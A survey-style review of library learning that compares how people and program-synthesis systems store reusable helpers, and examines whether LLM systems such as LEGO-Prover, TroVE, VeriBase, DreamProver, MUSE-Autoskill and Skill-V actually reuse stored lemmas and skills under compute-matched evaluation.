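Real systems have shown this sensitivity too. In the maze experiments with Adaptive Levin Search, the solution for goal 5 made goal 6 harder to find. Minton reported that PRODIGY's learning was sensitive to the choice and order of its training problems, so he arranged them to get gradually harder. Zito-Wolf objects that a suitable training set will not always be available and wishes the effect had been measured.

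Forgetgol partly avoids the problem by finding the easy tasks itself. But this works only because it has all the tasks from the start, and it spends search time on every task it cannot yet solve. Cropper's results therefore don't show how well the library would have worked if someone else had chosen the order of the tasks.

### Compressing past tasks or preparing for future ones

DreamCoder and Stitch choose functions that shorten the solutions they already have. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues, 2026) calls this retrospective compression. Prospective compression instead chooses functions that the learner expects will shorten all its solutions, including those to tasks it has not yet seen.

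Hernandez Cano and colleagues score a stored item by multiplying its size by the number of solutions it appears in. Suppose the next four solutions all contain a part of size 3, and the first solution has size 5 in total. After one task, the whole solution scores 5 and the shared part scores 3, so a retrospective learner with room for one item stores the whole solution. After the second task, the part scores 6. A learner that predicted all four tasks would have scored the part 12 from the start.

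To see which approach people take, the researchers asked participants to build black-and-white patterns on a ten-by-ten grid. Participants started with six simple shapes, including a diagonal line and a square, and seven operations, such as adding, subtracting and reflecting shapes. They could save anything they built as a helper and use it in later tasks.

In the first experiment, most of the 14 patterns were modifications of earlier ones, so it made sense to save finished patterns. In the second, the 16 patterns came in groups of four. Each group combined a hidden shape with simple shapes in four ways: adding them to it, subtracting them from it, keeping the overlap, and adding them to its inverse. Here it made more sense to save the hidden shape than any finished pattern. Each experiment had 30 participants, although according to an appendix, four were excluded from the first and five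 from the second.

Participants built 92% of the patterns correctly in the first experiment and 82% in the second, and saved just over one helper per pattern. Their correct solutions averaged about four steps, compared with about nine operations without helpers. The number of steps stayed roughly constant even as the patterns became more complex.

The researchers compared these results with six computer models:

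| Model | What it stores | Completed both sequences? |
|---|---|---|
| No library | Nothing | No |
| Greedy | Each finished solution | No |
| Probabilistic | Randomly chosen parts of solutions | No |
| Retrospective compression | Parts that best compress past solutions | Yes |
| Language model | Helpers it writes itself | Yes |
| Language model with task history | Helpers it writes itself | Yes |

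The greedy model stores whole solutions, as OOPS does, but cannot edit them as OOPS can. It completed the first sequence of patterns. In the second, the useful shapes were parts of solutions, and the model failed from the ninth pattern onward.

Hernandez Cano and colleagues measured how well the helpers from the three models that finished would compress all the solutions in the sequence, including later ones. They also calculated the best helpers that retrospective compression could have chosen with knowledge of the whole sequence. People and the retrospective model both came close to this standard in the first experiment. In the second, people again came close, but the retrospective model fell behind. People's helpers also compressed the solutions better than the language models' helpers in both experiments.

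This suggests that people noticed how the tasks were organized and saved parts they expected to need. But the researchers pooled the participants' libraries and used the helpers people created most often, which removes individual mistakes, so the comparison doesn't show that a typical person built a better library than the retrospective model. People may also prefer to save certain shapes, such as crosses, for reasons the language models don't capture.

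The better library did not lead to more solved tasks either. The retrospective model completed every pattern, while people got almost a fifth of the patterns in the second experiment wrong. People could not undo a step, so some of these errors may have been unrelated to their helpers.

Hernandez Cano and colleagues did not build a model that predicts future tasks and chooses helpers for them. Such a model would have to infer how the sequence of tasks is generated, and a wrong prediction would add entries to the library that later searches have to consider but never use.

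## Do language-model systems reuse what they store?

The language models in the pattern-building study wrote their own helpers when prompted, without a separate compression algorithm. Since 2023, researchers have built many systems that assemble whole libraries this way. The model writes functions or lemmas, the system stores them, and later prompts include some of them. The model's weights don't change, so anything the system learns has to be in the library. Many of these systems score higher than the same model without a library, and their designers usually attribute the improvement to the library.

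### Use, direct reuse and soft reuse

A solution can use a stored item without reusing it. Suppose a system writes a lemma (a proved statement that helps to prove others) for a problem, stores it, and retrieves it on the next attempt at the same problem. The lemma may be essential to the proof, but it has helped with only one problem. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, therefore count a lemma as reused n times only if it appears in n + 1 proofs. If a system builds its library on separate training tasks, every use on a test task is already reuse.

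LEGO-Prover, a system that writes formal proofs of competition problems, stores lemmas in a library. One problem asks for the product (2 + 3)(2^2 + 3^2)(2^4 + 3^4) and so on, up to the factor with exponent 64. Its proof repeated, almost word for word, a library lemma that gives the product of the first n such factors as 3^(2^n) − 2^(2^n). Few other problems involve that product, so there is little chance to reuse the lemma. LEGO-Prover did directly reuse the lemma a^(mn) = (a^m)^n, which appeared unchanged in the proofs of two different problems.

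*LEGO-Prover* (Wang, Xin and colleagues) describes a case in which the model imitated the proof of a stored lemma. The system retrieved a lemma, proved by induction, stating that 4 × 8 × … × 4n equals 4^n · n!. The problem did not need this result, but the model solved it by writing a similar induction to show that the product of (ak + a)/(ak), for k from 1 to n, is n + 1. If the stored lemma came from a different problem, this is soft reuse.

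### How three systems build their libraries

LEGO-Prover receives a problem with an informal proof and tries to write a formal proof that Isabelle, a proof-checking program, will accept:

1. The part called the prover rewrites the informal proof in small steps and lists lemmas that might help.
2. It retrieves similar lemmas from the library.
3. It writes a formal proof, with the retrieved lemmas in its prompt.
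4. Isabelle checks the proof. If the check fails, the system returns to the problem later, for up to 100 attempts.

Meanwhile, a second component, the evolver, tries to prove the lemmas on the list. It also rewrites stored lemmas in more general forms, for example by replacing specific numbers with variables. Wang and colleagues tested the system on miniF2F, a collection of competition problems written in formal language. The system solved 57.0% of the validation problems and 50.0% of the test problems, compared with 48.0% and 45.5% for the best earlier results.

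TroVE answers each question by writing 15 Python programs: five without the library, five with the library in the prompt, and five that also define a new function. It returns the most common answer. It adds new functions from successful programs to the library and periodically removes rarely used ones. According to *TroVE* (2024), its solutions are simpler and more accurate than those of earlier methods, its libraries are smaller, and people can check its programs 31% faster. On TabMWP, a set of school mathematics questions about small tables, the reported accuracy rose from 36% to 47%.

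AgentOptimizer, which Shaokun Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, builds its library before the test. A model works on 20 training problems and repeatedly adds, revises or deletes Python functions to improve its results. It then receives these functions as tools for 80 test problems. Reported accuracy on precalculus problems rose from 53.8% to 62.5%.

### Why a higher score does not show reuse

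A system with a library often makes more attempts than its baseline. If each attempt at a problem has a 10% chance of success, and a proof checker can recognize a correct answer, the chance of solving the problem is 41% with five independent attempts and 79% with 15. TroVE generated 15 programs per question, while its baseline generated five.

Building a library can also give the system extra chances to correct its mistakes. When a LEGO-Prover proof fails, the evolver keeps working on the lemmas that the proof needed, so the next attempt at the same problem may succeed. The original evaluation gave LEGO-Prover and its baseline, Draft-Sketch-Prove, the same number of attempts, but did not count the computing used by the evolver. In *Is This LLM Library Learning?*, Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026) estimate that each LEGO-Prover attempt takes 6 to 14 times as much computing as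 a baseline attempt.

Evaluations of other systems, such as the Minecraft agent Voyager, have also counted steps or attempts without accounting for how much computation each one uses. A compute-matched comparison avoids this by giving the system with a library and the baseline without one the same total amount of computation.

### What the logs contained

Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) made the first close check for reuse in *Library Learning Doesn't*. They examined LEGO-Prover's released logs, which cover 495 solved problems from four runs. LEGO-Prover learned more than 20,000 lemmas in these runs, but only 1,233, about 6%, reached the prover in the final solving steps. One lemma appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in three. A search for lemma names, which also finds lemmas that the model had edited, found six that were each reused once.

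TroVE's designers had not released logs, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues reran the system on MATH, a set of competition questions in seven subjects. TroVE learned 15 functions, all in three of the subjects. Across 3,201 questions, correct solutions reused only two of these functions, `is_perfect_square` once and `is_prime` twice.

Direct reuse was therefore far too rare to explain the reported gains, but the stored items might still have helped in less visible ways. To test this, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues gave LEGO-Prover a separate store for each problem, so that no lemma could pass from one problem to another, and left most of the rest of the system unchanged. This version solved one fewer problem than the original. The test had only 12 problems and two trials, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

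When TroVE's library-using mode was switched off and the total number of attempts kept at 15, accuracy rose in three of the four subjects tested, significantly in two. In number theory, it rose from 25.8% to 29.0%. It fell slightly in geometry, where the library contained only import statements such as `import math`. The attempts that used the library had mostly replaced better ones.

### Looking for less obvious reuse

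In their 2026 study, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues repeated the LEGO-Prover tests with five models and found 76 cases in which a proof contained a stored lemma in full. Only one lemma, the rule for exponents, appeared in full in the proofs of two problems.

Soft use of a lemma is measured by the share of its words that appear in the proof in the same order. A proof that contains 48 of a lemma's 50 words in order scores 0.96. A task shows soft reuse at a given threshold if its proof matches a stored lemma that another task's proof also matches. Almost no tasks showed soft reuse at a threshold of 0.7, and none did at higher thresholds, although 30–40% of tasks still showed soft use of a lemma that no other task used.

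The score can be misleadingly high because formal proofs share a lot of standard wording. A lemma stating that k^12 = (k^6)^2 scored 0.71 against the proof about powers of 2 and 3, although that proof does not depend on the lemma or use its method. For this reason, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues had already compared the lemmas the prover retrieved with lemmas it was never given. The retrieved lemmas were more likely to match one proof closely but no more likely to match two, so the prover evidently did use its lemmas, but each for only one problem.

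The 2026 study also checked whether proofs reused a lemma's ideas in different words. It used embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, to compare each lemma with the proofs for which the system had retrieved it. Lemmas tended to be much closer to the most similar proof than to the second most similar. This is weaker evidence against reuse, because a lemma written for one problem will resemble that problem's proof most, even if it also gave the model a useful idea for another.

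### LEGO-Prover at the baseline's cost

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues measured computing by the price of the input and output text, or by the number of tokens (pieces of text a few characters long) for models with no price. They gave LEGO-Prover fewer attempts per problem so that it used about as much computing as Draft-Sketch-Prove. With GPT-4o, this meant nine attempts instead of 50.

| Model | Share of test set | Baseline | LEGO-Prover, same cost | LEGO-Prover, all attempts | Cost of all attempts |
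|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | 23.1% | 23.8% | 29.3% | 5.5 times baseline |
| o3-mini | 10% | 19.4% | 15.3% | 27.8% | 13 times |
| Qwen3-14B | 10% | 20.8% | 15.3% | 30.6% | 16 times |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 35.9% | 17.5% | 25.8% | 5.8 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 8.2% | 15.7% | 29.0% | 6.0 times |

With GPT-4o, LEGO-Prover reached 29.3% for about $125. At $22.60 it reached 23.8%, while the baseline scored 23.1% for $22.90. The subset has about 49 problems, so the 0.7-point difference at similar cost is less than one problem per run.

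Cutting the number of attempts might be unfair to a system whose library needs time to grow, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also tried giving the baseline more attempts instead. The baseline generally matched or beat LEGO-Prover across the range of budgets, although running o3-mini for long enough was too expensive.

Llama 3.1 was the exception. With it, LEGO-Prover solved almost twice as many problems as the baseline at the same cost. The researchers repeated the test in which each problem has its own store with this model, this time on all 244 test problems. LEGO-Prover solved 30.9% without sharing and 29.0% with it, so its advantage with Llama did not come from reuse across problems. The researchers suggest that this model may be better at improving a draft than at writing a proof from scratch.

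### Gains without reuse, and reuse without gains

To compare a baseline with TroVE, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues let the baseline write 15 programs per question. In a check on table questions, the baseline used 87% as many tokens as TroVE, so the comparison slightly favours TroVE. With Llama 3.1, the baseline did better on nine of the ten sets of questions, and TroVE was ahead by less than a point on precalculus. The results with CodeLlama, an older model, were more mixed. The table includes all the sets on which TroVE was ahead with CodeLlama, and the two other sets with the most reuse. The reuse column counts how many times learned functions appear in correct answers.

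| Questions (CodeLlama) | Reuses of learned functions | Baseline, 15 programs | TroVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0 | 26.7% | 29.1% |
| Precalculus | 0 | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Counting | 10 | 23.6% | 26.9% |
| Number theory | 183 | 28.0% | 29.6% |
| Prealgebra | 128 | 32.8% | 32.3% |
| TabMWP tables | 8,790 | 45.4% | 40.1% |

TroVE's advantage in algebra and precalculus can't come from learned functions, because no correct answer there reused any. The advantage may come from mixing three prompts, which may produce more varied programs than one prompt, or from the stored import statements. On TabMWP, TroVE was five points behind, even though its correct answers reused learned functions thousands of times. With Llama 3.1, it was seven points behind, again with thousands of reuses.

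Most of the reused functions do very little. The most popular ones on TabMWP add up a column, calculate a total cost, or find a median or a mode. The model can write these correctly in a line or two, so storing them saves almost nothing. Some stored functions are also wrong. For example, `is_cube` checks whether x^3 equals x, which is true only for −1, 0 and 1.

The same researchers had reported only three reuses in 2024, compared with the thousands in 2026. The earlier study tested TroVE only on MATH, where reuse of its functions remained rare in 2026. CodeLlama's correct answers reused them 321 times in 48,015 attempts with the library. Tables offer far more opportunities for reuse because TabMWP questions repeatedly require totals and averages. The 2026 figures also include every attempt with the library, with five per question and three runs added together, so a single question can contribute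 many times.

AgentOptimizer also reuses its functions without outperforming the baseline. On precalculus with GPT-4o, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues counted 89 reuses across 148 correct solutions, but the system scored 61.7% and the baseline 63.3%. Including training, AgentOptimizer cost about $11 and the baseline about $2. Most of its functions were thin wrappers around a standard algebra package, which the baseline could call directly through Python. These runs used different models and a different random sample of problems from the original experiment, so they don't prove that the original gain was an error.

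### Three replies to the negative results

The test sets may offer little to reuse. After looking through MATH, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspected in 2024 that its questions are too varied for shared functions and that Python's standard libraries already cover what the questions have in common. If so, even an excellent library learner would store almost nothing of value on MATH. This is a good reason not to conclude that language models are incapable of library learning, but it doesn't support the claim that reuse produced the reported gains.

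The models may also have been too weak to write general tools reliably. The 2026 study suggests this as a possible cause because models can do well with libraries that people have written. It tested models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which are well behind those of late 2026. But a stronger model may not be enough. With the much newer GPT-5.3-Codex, a library similar to LEGO-Prover's raised the number of inequalities proved only from 55 to 61 out of 154.

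Stored items may also help in ways that comparing text cannot detect, as with OOPS's Hanoi solver. Removing sharing is a better test for such effects because it removes every benefit that passes between tasks. The result with Llama on all of miniF2F is therefore stronger evidence than any of the similarity scores, but it covers only one model, and the 2024 test with GPT-4o-mini was very small.

### Starting from correct programs

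*ReGAL* (2024) starts with training questions and their correct programs, so it doesn't have to solve anything before it can build a library. It groups similar questions and has GPT-3.5 rewrite their programs in batches, moving shared code into helper functions. It then tests and corrects the helpers and discards those that aren't useful. Other models use the remaining helpers to write programs for new questions.

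The helpers come from separate training questions, so every call to one in these new programs is direct reuse, which makes the design well suited to measuring reuse. A gain in accuracy would still need a compute-matched comparison that includes the compute used for all the rewriting and checking. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues reviewed the field in 2026, they knew of no language-model library system whose evaluation had controlled for compute, so ReGAL's gains don't yet meet that standard.

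### VeriBase: theorems about code

Software verification involves writing a program and proving that it meets its specification. Programs share many basic operations, such as sorting a list or finding its largest element, so the same properties of these operations have to be proved again and again. Verification should therefore offer more to reuse than a varied set of competition questions.

In *VeriBase*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a library from 4,191 such tasks in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The system first solves as many tasks as it can. It then makes the code more general and adapts the theorems about it. For instance, it turns a function that sorts numbers by their last digit into one that sorts anything by any key. Finally, it merges overlapping items and leaves out those that are trivial or already covered. The general library contains 1,609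 pieces of code and 3,239 theorems. The researchers also built a smaller specific library for each set of test tasks.

Zhang and colleagues tested three models on three sets of tasks. The average success rate was 63.0% without a library, 73.0% with the general library, and 78.5% with both libraries. In the 661 successful runs with both libraries, the models referred to stored code by name in 117 and to stored theorems by name in 173. In 83 of these runs, they used code together with its own theorems. The models therefore explicitly and directly reused stored items in between 26% and 31% of the successes, and the true share may be higher because the count omits indirect references. The models succeeded in 130 more runs with both libraries than without a library, so reuse was frequent enough to account for the whole gain, although the count doesn't show which runs would have failed without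 it.

In one case, the library had gained a function from a problem about chairs in a waiting room. The function finds the largest number in a list. An agent then used it and two theorems about it in a problem about overlapping intervals. The agent finished in 213 seconds, while without the libraries it had run out of time after half an hour.

An agent might also benefit from seeing old solutions that haven't been turned into a library. Zhang and colleagues tested this with one model, GLM 5.2, on 100 tasks. It solved 69 without a library, 72 when it could search the original solutions, and 85 with the finished library. When the researchers skipped the merging step, the library was almost three times as large and the model solved only 65. This is good evidence that the library's quality mattered and that storing more code can hurt performance.

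The comparison only partly controlled for compute. Each task had a 30-minute limit in every setting, and runs with both libraries took 805 seconds on average instead of 1,117. Using both libraries lowered the cost per task by 14–33% for GLM 5.2 but raised it by 27–58% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Building the libraries for these three test sets cost about $632, slightly more than the roughly $597 it cost to run all three models on the test tasks without a library. With construction included, the runs with libraries cost about twice as much as the baseline, and nobody has tested how well the baseline would do with twice the budget. A library that serves thousands of later tasks would easily justify its construction cost, especially with a model like GLM 5.2, for which it also lowers the cost of each task.

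### DreamProver: a small library of lemmas

*DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) alternates between solving problems and building a library, as DreamCoder does, but works on mathematical proofs in Lean. The system tries to prove about 100 training theorems per field and breaks the hard ones into smaller statements. It then groups similar statements, asks a model for lemmas that would help prove the statements in each group, and keeps the lemmas it can prove. When the library is full, it drops the lemmas that proofs use least. After five rounds, each field has fewer than 100 lemmas, few enough to include in every prompt.

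DreamProver learned 155 lemmas for inequalities, number theory and combinatorics, and used 83 of them in proofs of new theorems. Of the 167 proofs it found with GPT-5.3-Codex, 118 used at least one of these lemmas. Reuse was most frequent in inequalities, where 35 lemmas were used a total of 93 times. In the other two fields, most of the lemmas that were used appeared only once or twice. Many of the lemmas are textbook results, such as Fermat's little theorem, which the model can probably state without the library. But a stored lemma comes with a proof that Lean accepts, so the model doesn't have to write one.

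The library also made a large difference to the results. When Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 154 inequalities, it proved 104 with its library and 55 without it. It proved only 53 when it kept the library but no longer grouped similar statements. The poor result of the library modelled on LEGO-Prover's comes from the same experiment. Careful selection seems to have mattered more than having a library.

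The published token counts don't include the version of DreamProver without a library. That version probably produced at least as much text as the full system, because it failed more often and the system tries again after a failure. But the full system's prompts were longer because they contained the library.

The DreamProver paper compares the system's token use with that of Hilbert, an earlier system that breaks a proof into smaller parts but stores no lemmas for later problems. DreamProver wrote about half as much text per test problem. Including the text from training, its total was about the same as Hilbert's, and it proved 167 theorems to Hilbert's 122. Measured by generated text, this is close to a compute-matched comparison that includes training. But the two systems differ in more than the library, so the result cannot isolate the effect of reuse.

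### Measurements that would establish reuse

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues ask future evaluations to report accuracy at equal computing budgets, along with the amount of direct or soft reuse. They also propose a set of artificial tasks built from a known library. If a system failed to find that library, its designers could no longer blame the tasks for having nothing to share. For ordinary test sets, the existing studies suggest four measurements:

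1. **Count the later tasks that each item helps to solve.** The count should include only correct solutions and count each task once. It should list separately any functions that merely repeat a standard one.
2. **Give each task its own library.** If attempts, prompts and corrections stay the same, any drop in performance measures everything that sharing contributes, including soft reuse.
3. **Give the baseline the full budget.** This budget should include building the library and reading it in every prompt. Testing several budgets would show whether the baseline catches up, and how many later tasks the library must serve before it pays for itself.
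4. **Remove reused items and run the same tasks again.** Several runs are necessary, because a model's answers vary. If the model solves the tasks just as often and as cheaply without an item, it was reusing something it didn't need.

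## Skill libraries that agents revise

LEGO-Prover and TroVE store individual lemmas and functions. Language-model agents that edit files, run programs and operate other software often store larger units called skills. A skill is a written procedure for one kind of task, stored outside the model so that an agent can load it when needed. In many recent systems the agent writes its own skills and later rewrites or deletes them, whereas OOPS never changes or deletes its frozen programs. Agents can therefore repair faulty skills, but a procedure that once worked is no longer guaranteed to stay the same.

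### What a skill contains

Li (2026) surveys 124 papers in *Dynamic Agent Skills* and finds six meanings of "skill", ranging from programs and short written lessons to small sets of trained weights. A skill is often a folder built around a text file called `SKILL.md`. The file contains the skill's name, a description of what it does and when to use it, and instructions. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents, data and tests.

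*SELM* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) includes the text of several short skills from a library for spreadsheet tasks. One of them, `dynamic_date_handling`, is for calculations over date ranges that must exclude weekends or holidays. It contains no code, and its instructions have five steps: define the start and end with date functions, exclude weekends with the NETWORKDAYS function, include a list of holidays if there is one, check the range with IF statements, and test the result on sample data.

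In *How Agent Skills Evolve*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined 84,200 skills from GitHub. They found that 98.2% contain workflow instructions, but only 14.6% include scripts. About half explain what to do when something fails, and 35.2% include steps for checking the result.

An agent that runs a stored script unchanged reuses it directly. Following written instructions is closer to soft reuse because the agent has to work out the commands each time, so the same skill can succeed in one run and fail in the next.

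### From Voyager to a shared format

Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early agent with a skill library. It played the video game Minecraft by writing programs, used feedback from the game to correct them, and stored them as skills for later use.

In October 2025 the AI company Anthropic introduced Agent Skills, the folder format built around `SKILL.md`, and two months later it released the format as an open standard. An agent first sees only the skills' names and descriptions. It reads a skill's full instructions only after choosing that skill, and opens the scripts or reference documents only if it needs them. This keeps most of a large library out of the prompt. People were still responsible for testing and revising the skills.

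Systems that do this work themselves soon followed. Li's survey includes two papers from 2023, 19 from 2025 and 103 from the first five months of 2026. Most of these systems keep the model's weights fixed and change only the text and code around it.

### The life of a skill

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE-Autoskill*, describe an agent from ByteDance that manages its skills from creation to deletion. One of its test tasks is to write a controller for a car's adaptive cruise control. An automatic checker rejects the controller if it overshoots the target too far, settles at the wrong value or responds too slowly. The skill for this task goes through the following stages:

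1. **Solve the task.** The agent works without a skill and succeeds in two of five runs.
2. **Write the skill.** Starting from a successful run, it writes down the control equation, advice on tuning the controller, and the file format that the checker requires.
3. **Test it.** If the folder contains tests, the agent runs them in a sandbox, an isolated environment where errors do no damage. The skill must pass before it enters the library. A skill without tests gets weaker checks, such as whether it runs and whether it agrees with the run it came from. If a check fails, the agent edits the skill and tries again.
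4. **Store and retrieve it.** The skill's name and description go into a catalogue that the agent sees at the start of each task.
5. **Keep notes.** After using the skill, the agent can record what went wrong, or which inputs caused trouble, in a notes file attached to the skill.
6. **Revise, merge or delete it.** The agent corrects skills that produce errors, combines skills that overlap, and drops those that keep failing or go unused.

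With the skill, the agent solved the cruise-control task in all five runs.

The tests in stage 3 are a limited safeguard because the agent writes them itself, so a misunderstanding of the task can end up in both the skill and its tests. Lin and colleagues also found tests in only 8% of the 50 skill folders that their agent wrote. The experiments provide little evidence about stages 5 and 6, because each skill came from a single run.

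### Skills written by people and by models

Lin and colleagues tested the agent on two benchmarks designed for skills. SkillsBench contains practical tasks, such as filling in a financial workbook, together with skills written by people. The researchers ran 75 tasks five times each. SkillLearnBench has 20 tasks in 100 variants, and they ran each variant once. They compared MUSE-Autoskill with three other agents, and all four used GPT-5.5.

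| Benchmark and agent | No skills | Skills the agent wrote | Skills people wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench, MUSE-Autoskill | 47.0% | 53.4% | 59.7% |
| SkillsBench, Codex | 44.8% | 47.5% | 57.6% |
| SkillsBench, Claude Code | 42.4% | 44.3% | 56.2% |
| SkillLearnBench, MUSE-Autoskill | 43% | 48% | 72% |
| SkillLearnBench, Codex | 39% | 40% | 68% |
| SkillLearnBench, Claude Code | 33% | 37% | 63% |

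On SkillLearnBench, skills written by people added between 29 and 30 percentage points, while the agents' own skills added between one and five. With only 100 runs per setting, the small gains from the agents' skills could be due to chance.

On SkillsBench, MUSE-Autoskill produced usable skills for 47 of the 75 tasks, and Lin and colleagues scored the other 28 as zero. The published averages imply that the agent also scored zero on those 28 tasks when it had no skills. On the 47 tasks, its own skills raised the score from 74.9% to 85.2%, compared with 81.2% for human-written skills. On the other 28, human-written skills raised the score to about 24%. The agent's own skills therefore made it more reliable at tasks it could already solve some of the time, while human-written skills could also supply knowledge that it had no way of getting from its own successes.

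Even the gain on the 47 tasks may overestimate what a library would add in ordinary use. The researchers tested each skill on the task it came from, so the gain doesn't show that skills can be reused on other tasks. They acknowledge that this may overstate the benefit. Each skill also came from a run that had passed the benchmark's checker, and agents in ordinary use often have no such checker.

The results varied widely between tasks. On two tasks, one involving a workbook and the other a data-processing program, the agent's own skills raised its success rate from 20% to 100%. On `hvac-control`, where the agent regulates the temperature in a simulated room, the rate fell from 80% to 20%. The skill contained a calibration routine that had worked in the original run. In new runs the measurements varied, and the routine sometimes chose settings that made the controller fail. Without the skill,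 the agent did better by trial and error.

Skills can also help an agent that didn't write them. On the same 47 tasks, an agent called Hermes scored 59.0% without skills, 64.3% with human-written skills and 82.8% with those from MUSE-Autoskill. But when Hermes used the skills Codex had written, its overall score on the 75 tasks did not improve.

None of these comparisons is fully compute-matched. MUSE-Autoskill used a median of 499,000 tokens per run with its own skills and 579,000 without skills, so longer runs cannot explain its gain. Writing a skill took another 364,000 tokens, which the agent would save back after about five uses. But Codex used 922,000 tokens per run with its own skills and 325,000 without them. Nobody tested how well the agents would do without skills if they were given the extra tokens.

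### Skills for robots

*Explore, Execute, Evolve* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a robotics test with newer models and equal time limits. It presents RoboSkill, in which an agent controls a robot arm by writing code. After each task, the agent reviews what happened and creates or updates a skill, which combines written advice with the code the agent ran.

The main experiment used ten simulated tasks, each tested under four conditions that differed from the one in which the agent had built its skill. Every run could last up to four hours, with or without skills, and the agent could reset the scene. Skills raised the share of runs that succeeded before any reset for all four models: from 72.5% to 97.5% for GPT-6 Astra, from 27.5% to 52.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 85.0% to 97.5% for Fable 5.1, and from 60.0% to 80.0% for Opus 5. Given enough time, three of the models completed nearly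 every task without skills, so skills mainly helped them finish sooner. Opus 5 needed 22 minutes on average with skills and 81 without.

These agents had access to a skill learned on the same task. In a separate test, each agent received only one skill, learned on a different task. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 30% to 44%. Opus 5's rate fell from 60% to 56%, though it still finished much faster. The evidence that skills transfer between tasks is therefore weaker than the evidence that agents improve at the same task under new conditions. The time limits also exclude the work of building the skills.

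### When the environment changes

Suppose an agent has a skill called `monthly_total` that adds up the amounts in column D of a sales file. Another skill, `quarterly_report`, runs it on three files and adds the results. Then the accounting software changes, and new files have order numbers in column D and the amounts in column E.

If the library is frozen, `monthly_total` still works on every old file, but on new files it adds up order numbers and returns a wrong total without an error message. The agent could add a new skill for the new files, but `quarterly_report` would still call the old one. Freezing a skill does not preserve the conditions under which it worked, and the proof that OOPS keeps its earlier solutions has the same limit.

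If the agent can revise the skill, it might replace D with E. The skill then works on new files but fails on old ones. As a result, `quarterly_report` gives the wrong answer for last year and for any quarter in which the format changed halfway through, even though nobody has edited it.

A better revision would look for the column headed "Amount", which works on both kinds of file. But the agent can confirm this only if it has kept some old files to test the revision on. It could also store the revision as version 2 and let `quarterly_report` use version 1 until `quarterly_report` has passed tests with version 2. The Hanoi solver gets similar protection by tying each call to a particular stored program.

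Looking up the column heading works because the skill stores a way of finding the column instead of its position. RoboSkill can do something similar. In one run, the robot failed to grasp a package because the agent had misjudged the height of the table. The agent then lowered the arm until it touched the surface and measured about 0.446 metres. A skill that stored the measuring procedure could adapt to another table, where this number would fail. However, measuring again is not always safe, as the calibration routine in `hvac-control` showed.

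### Skill-V: versions with testable conditions

A system that revises its skills has to decide which changes to accept. *Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives each skill a purpose, a procedure, a set of checks and a version number. The checks cover when the skill applies and what the record of an attempt should or should not contain, such as required steps and forbidden actions. A language model can propose changes to the procedure and the checks, but it must not change the protected parts of the purpose.

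After each attempt, Skill-V compares the checks with the outcome. If an attempt passes the checks but the task fails, the checks may be too lenient. If the attempt fails the checks but the task succeeds, they may be too strict. Ma and colleagues give an example of each:

- A skill for keeping count of objects accepted an attempt in which the agent collected one object, although the task required two. The revision counts distinct objects.
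- A skill for avoiding repetition treated any two identical actions in a row as a loop, and so rejected a successful attempt. The revision waits for three.

Before accepting a revision, Skill-V applies the old and new checks to stored attempts. The new check must not contradict the recorded outcomes more often than the old one or reject more of the successful attempts. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of successes it accepts and the share of failures it rejects) must not be lower. These conditions rule out regressions but don't require the new check to be good. The revised repetition skill still rejected two thirds of the successful attempts, and Skill-V accepted it because its balanced accuracy had risen from 0.50 to 0.67.

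The researchers tested Skill-V on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Unlike most systems of this kind, Skill-V also trains the model's weights, using reinforcement learning. Its baselines include training without a library and three other systems that combine training with stored experience.

| System | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Training without a library (GRPO) | 77.6% | 66.1% |
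| SkillRL | 89.9% | 72.7% |
| RetroAgent | 94.9% | 82.3% |
| Skill1 | 97.5% | 82.9% |
| Skill-V | 95.3% | 85.9% |

Skill1 did better on ALFWorld, but its library had grown to 5,000 skills, while Skill-V had about 200 entries.

To separate the library's effect from that of training, Ma and colleagues fixed the trained model's weights and changed only its library. The model solved 78.6% of ALFWorld tasks without skills, 89.0% with the initial library and 95.3% with the final one. Adding and revising skills therefore raised the success rate by about six percentage points over the initial library.

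Other tests removed parts of the method. A system that only added skills reached 68.8%, less than the 73.4% of one whose library never changed. Without the replay test, the system accepted 46 revisions instead of 10, and its success rate was 75.0%. Careless changes may therefore be worse than none. All three success rates are below the 77.6% for training without any library, which is surprising because these systems started with useful skills. The tables give one figure per variant, so some of the difference may come from variation between training runs.

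The replay test can also block a necessary revision. Suppose Skill-V has stored ten successful attempts that used column D of the old sales files and two that used column E of the new ones. A check that requires column D wrongly rejects the two newer attempts. A check that requires column E rejects the ten older ones, so the system would keep the outdated check. A check based on the column heading would pass the test because it accepts all twelve. Ma and colleagues recognize that old records may mislead the system when an environment's rules change, and suggest giving them less weight over time.

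An accepted revision replaces the earlier version of a skill, so other skills cannot keep using the old version, and the version numbers serve only as a history. Skill-V also cannot delete anything. If a skill is based on a bad idea, the system can only narrow the conditions for using it.

### Selm: votes, edits and a graveyard

Selm, a system by Hu and colleagues, revises its skill library without changing the model's weights. After a batch of training tasks, a language model analyzes the attempts for each type of task separately. It then proposes adding, editing, or deleting skills, or voting them up or down. Each vote changes a skill's confidence score by one.

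A separate utility score reflects how well tasks went when the agent had the skill. If r is the average reward on those tasks in the latest batch, the utility u becomes 0.6u + 0.4r. When choosing skills for a new task, Selm gives this score a weight of 0.6 and the skill's relevance 0.4. A skill with relevance 0.9 and utility 0.2 scores 0.48, so it ranks below one with relevance 0.6 and utility 0.7, which scores 0.66. The agent receives the three skills with the highest scores.

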